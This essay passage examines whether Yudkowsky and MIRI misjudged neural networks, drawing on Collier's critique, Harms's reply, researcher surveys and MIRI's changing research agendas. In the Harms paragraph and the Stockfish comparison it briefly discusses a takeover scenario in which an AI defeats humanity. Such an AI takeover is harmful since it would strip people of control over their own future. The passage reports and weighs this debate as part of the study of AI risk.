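Collier finds it suspicious that Yudkowsky kept the same conclusion when his reasons for it changed. She argues that in 2006 he expected people to design AI by hand and thought its values would change drastically while it improved itself. In the 2025 book, he and Soares argue that AI will have alien values because companies grow it through training instead of designing it. Collier also thinks that training on human writing could count against this conclusion, since it teaches models human ways of thinking. For example, when chatbots have harmed users by flattering them, the cause has been easy to understand, because flattery keeps people coming back.

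Someone can reasonably hold the same conclusion after the technology changes. Suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance of disaster from a hand-designed AI and a 95 per cent chance from a trained one. Learning which kind companies will build can then move their estimate by at most 5 percentage points. Such a small change is justified if there are good arguments for both numbers. Collier's complaint is fair if they are confident in the second number only because they were confident in the first.

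Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replied that the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not depend on an AI suddenly improving itself. Harms, a novelist and AI safety researcher, noted that the AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity. He thinks gradual progress would help people learn, but they would still have only one chance with the first AI able to take over the world. He compares this to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers may have years of relevant experience with spacecraft but still get only one attempt.

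Harms shows that Yudkowsky's present argument doesn't need the most disputed part of the old one, but the type of AI still matters. One forum user replied to the MIRI employee that a claim as strong as near-certain extinction needs specific assumptions about how the technology works, and that whether neural networks think somewhat like people is therefore central. The comparison with Stockfish has a similar weakness. People are confident that Stockfish will win because it has repeatedly beaten strong players and because the rules of chess make its goal clear. An AI more powerful than humanity has no such record, so confidence that it would win has to come from arguments, some of which depend on how people build it.

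The type of AI mattered even more to what the institute did. If a few people with the right theory could build a general AI on cheap computers, a small non-profit could hope to build a safe one first. That plan made little sense once the leading systems needed thousands of expensive processors. If Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks, his plan to build powerful AI himself was a bad one, even if he was right to warn that such AI would be dangerous.

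### Who changed their minds, and when

Machine learning researchers changed their methods quickly but their expectations about general AI much more slowly. Speech researchers had largely switched to deep networks by 2012, and vision researchers by about 2015. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main conferences about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2061. By 2022 almost everyone in the field used neural networks, but the date had moved only to 2060. It moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release.

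Peter Norvig, the co-author of the AI textbook, described a similar reluctance in his comment under Aaronson's post. He found some of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts wildly optimistic and weakly argued, but many of the earlier ones had come true and had been better than his own. He had not resolved the conflict, though he leaned more toward Kurzweil as time passed. In 2014, Aaronson had wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but assumed the experts had a good reason. He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what language models could do, and then spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI.

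Some rationalists changed their minds about neural networks earlier than most researchers did. Jacob Cannell, who has long argued on LessWrong for AI modelled on the brain, says his main change of mind came sometime between 2010 and 2014. He had always regarded the brain as proof that a large neural network could work, but wasn't sure how hard it would be to find a similar design. Then he realised that gradient descent, with a few simple tricks, is a reasonable general approximation to Bayesian inference, and that it reliably finds good solutions when a network has more weights than it needs. He recalled that when networks were small, people assumed local minima were a major problem.

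Yudkowsky had noticed a simple case of the connection with Bayesian inference in 2008, when he pointed out that a suitable neural network can be exactly equivalent to naive Bayes, a basic probabilistic classifier. In the example of influenza, fever and cough, each symptom is an input of +1 if the patient has it and −1 if not. Fever is nine times as likely with influenza as without it, and a cough four times as likely, so the two weights are ln 9 = 2.197 and ln 4 = 1.386. The constant is the logarithm of the odds of influenza before the symptoms are known, ln(50/950) = −2.944. For a patient with both symptoms the sum is 0.639, which the S-shaped curve converts to a 65 per cent probability of influenza, the same answer as the graphical model gave.

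This equivalence covers a single unit whose weights are already known. Cannell made a much broader claim about what gradient descent does in a large network. Chris Mingard and colleagues found some support for it in 2021. They trained small networks many times from random starts, and the functions that training produced most often were generally the most probable ones under Bayesian inference. Yudkowsky had seen a link between neural networks and the methods he trusted, but he treated it as a reason to study Bayesian methods rather than to expect more from neural networks.

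MIRI's published research plans changed more slowly than Cannell's views. Its 2014 agenda, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, consisted of questions in logic, probability and decision theory, such as how an AI could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Neural networks had no special place in it. In 2016 Yudkowsky and three colleagues added a second agenda about systems that resemble current machine learning. One question in it was how a classifier could detect that its training examples are ambiguous, as the photographs in the tank story were. MIRI cut back this work the following year, after two of the four authors left.

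In 2018 Soares announced that MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent. Two years later, MIRI reported that this research had largely failed. The 2018 plan makes sense for someone who took neural networks seriously but thought they were unsafe. It also suggests that, six years after AlexNet, MIRI's leaders still thought a small group might find a workable alternative.

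In a comment in late 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that other people had made better predictions. He listed Demis Hassabis among those who had made correct bold predictions, for foreseeing "that deep learning would work at all". He also credited Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, with foreseeing that simply adding layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky probably would not have called Hassabis's prediction bold if he had confidently expected the same thing himself. In the same comment, he maintained that he had done better than Hanson in their debate. In a discussion with Ngo around then, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "some evidence" for Amodei's view, which he considered close to that of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress.

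Collier writes as if Yudkowsky had admitted to Lex Fridman in 2023 that his skepticism about neural networks was a mistake, while Branwen says that he admitted being wrong about the timing. The admission was narrower than Collier's description, because it concerned only how far researchers could get by adding layers to transformers. Transformers did not exist until 2017, so he wasn't retracting anything he wrote in 2008. He also did not say that more layers would be enough for general AI. In a 2023 TED talk, he guessed that an AI more intelligent than humanity would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

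It is still unclear when Yudkowsky began to take deep learning seriously as a route to general AI. A forum user recalled that he still favoured symbolic AI around 2016, and the claim spread through several discussions. Another user objected that Yudkowsky had already written in 2008 that traditional symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence. On 18 January 2026, the first user looked up the old Facebook comments, reported having misremembered important details, and asked readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.
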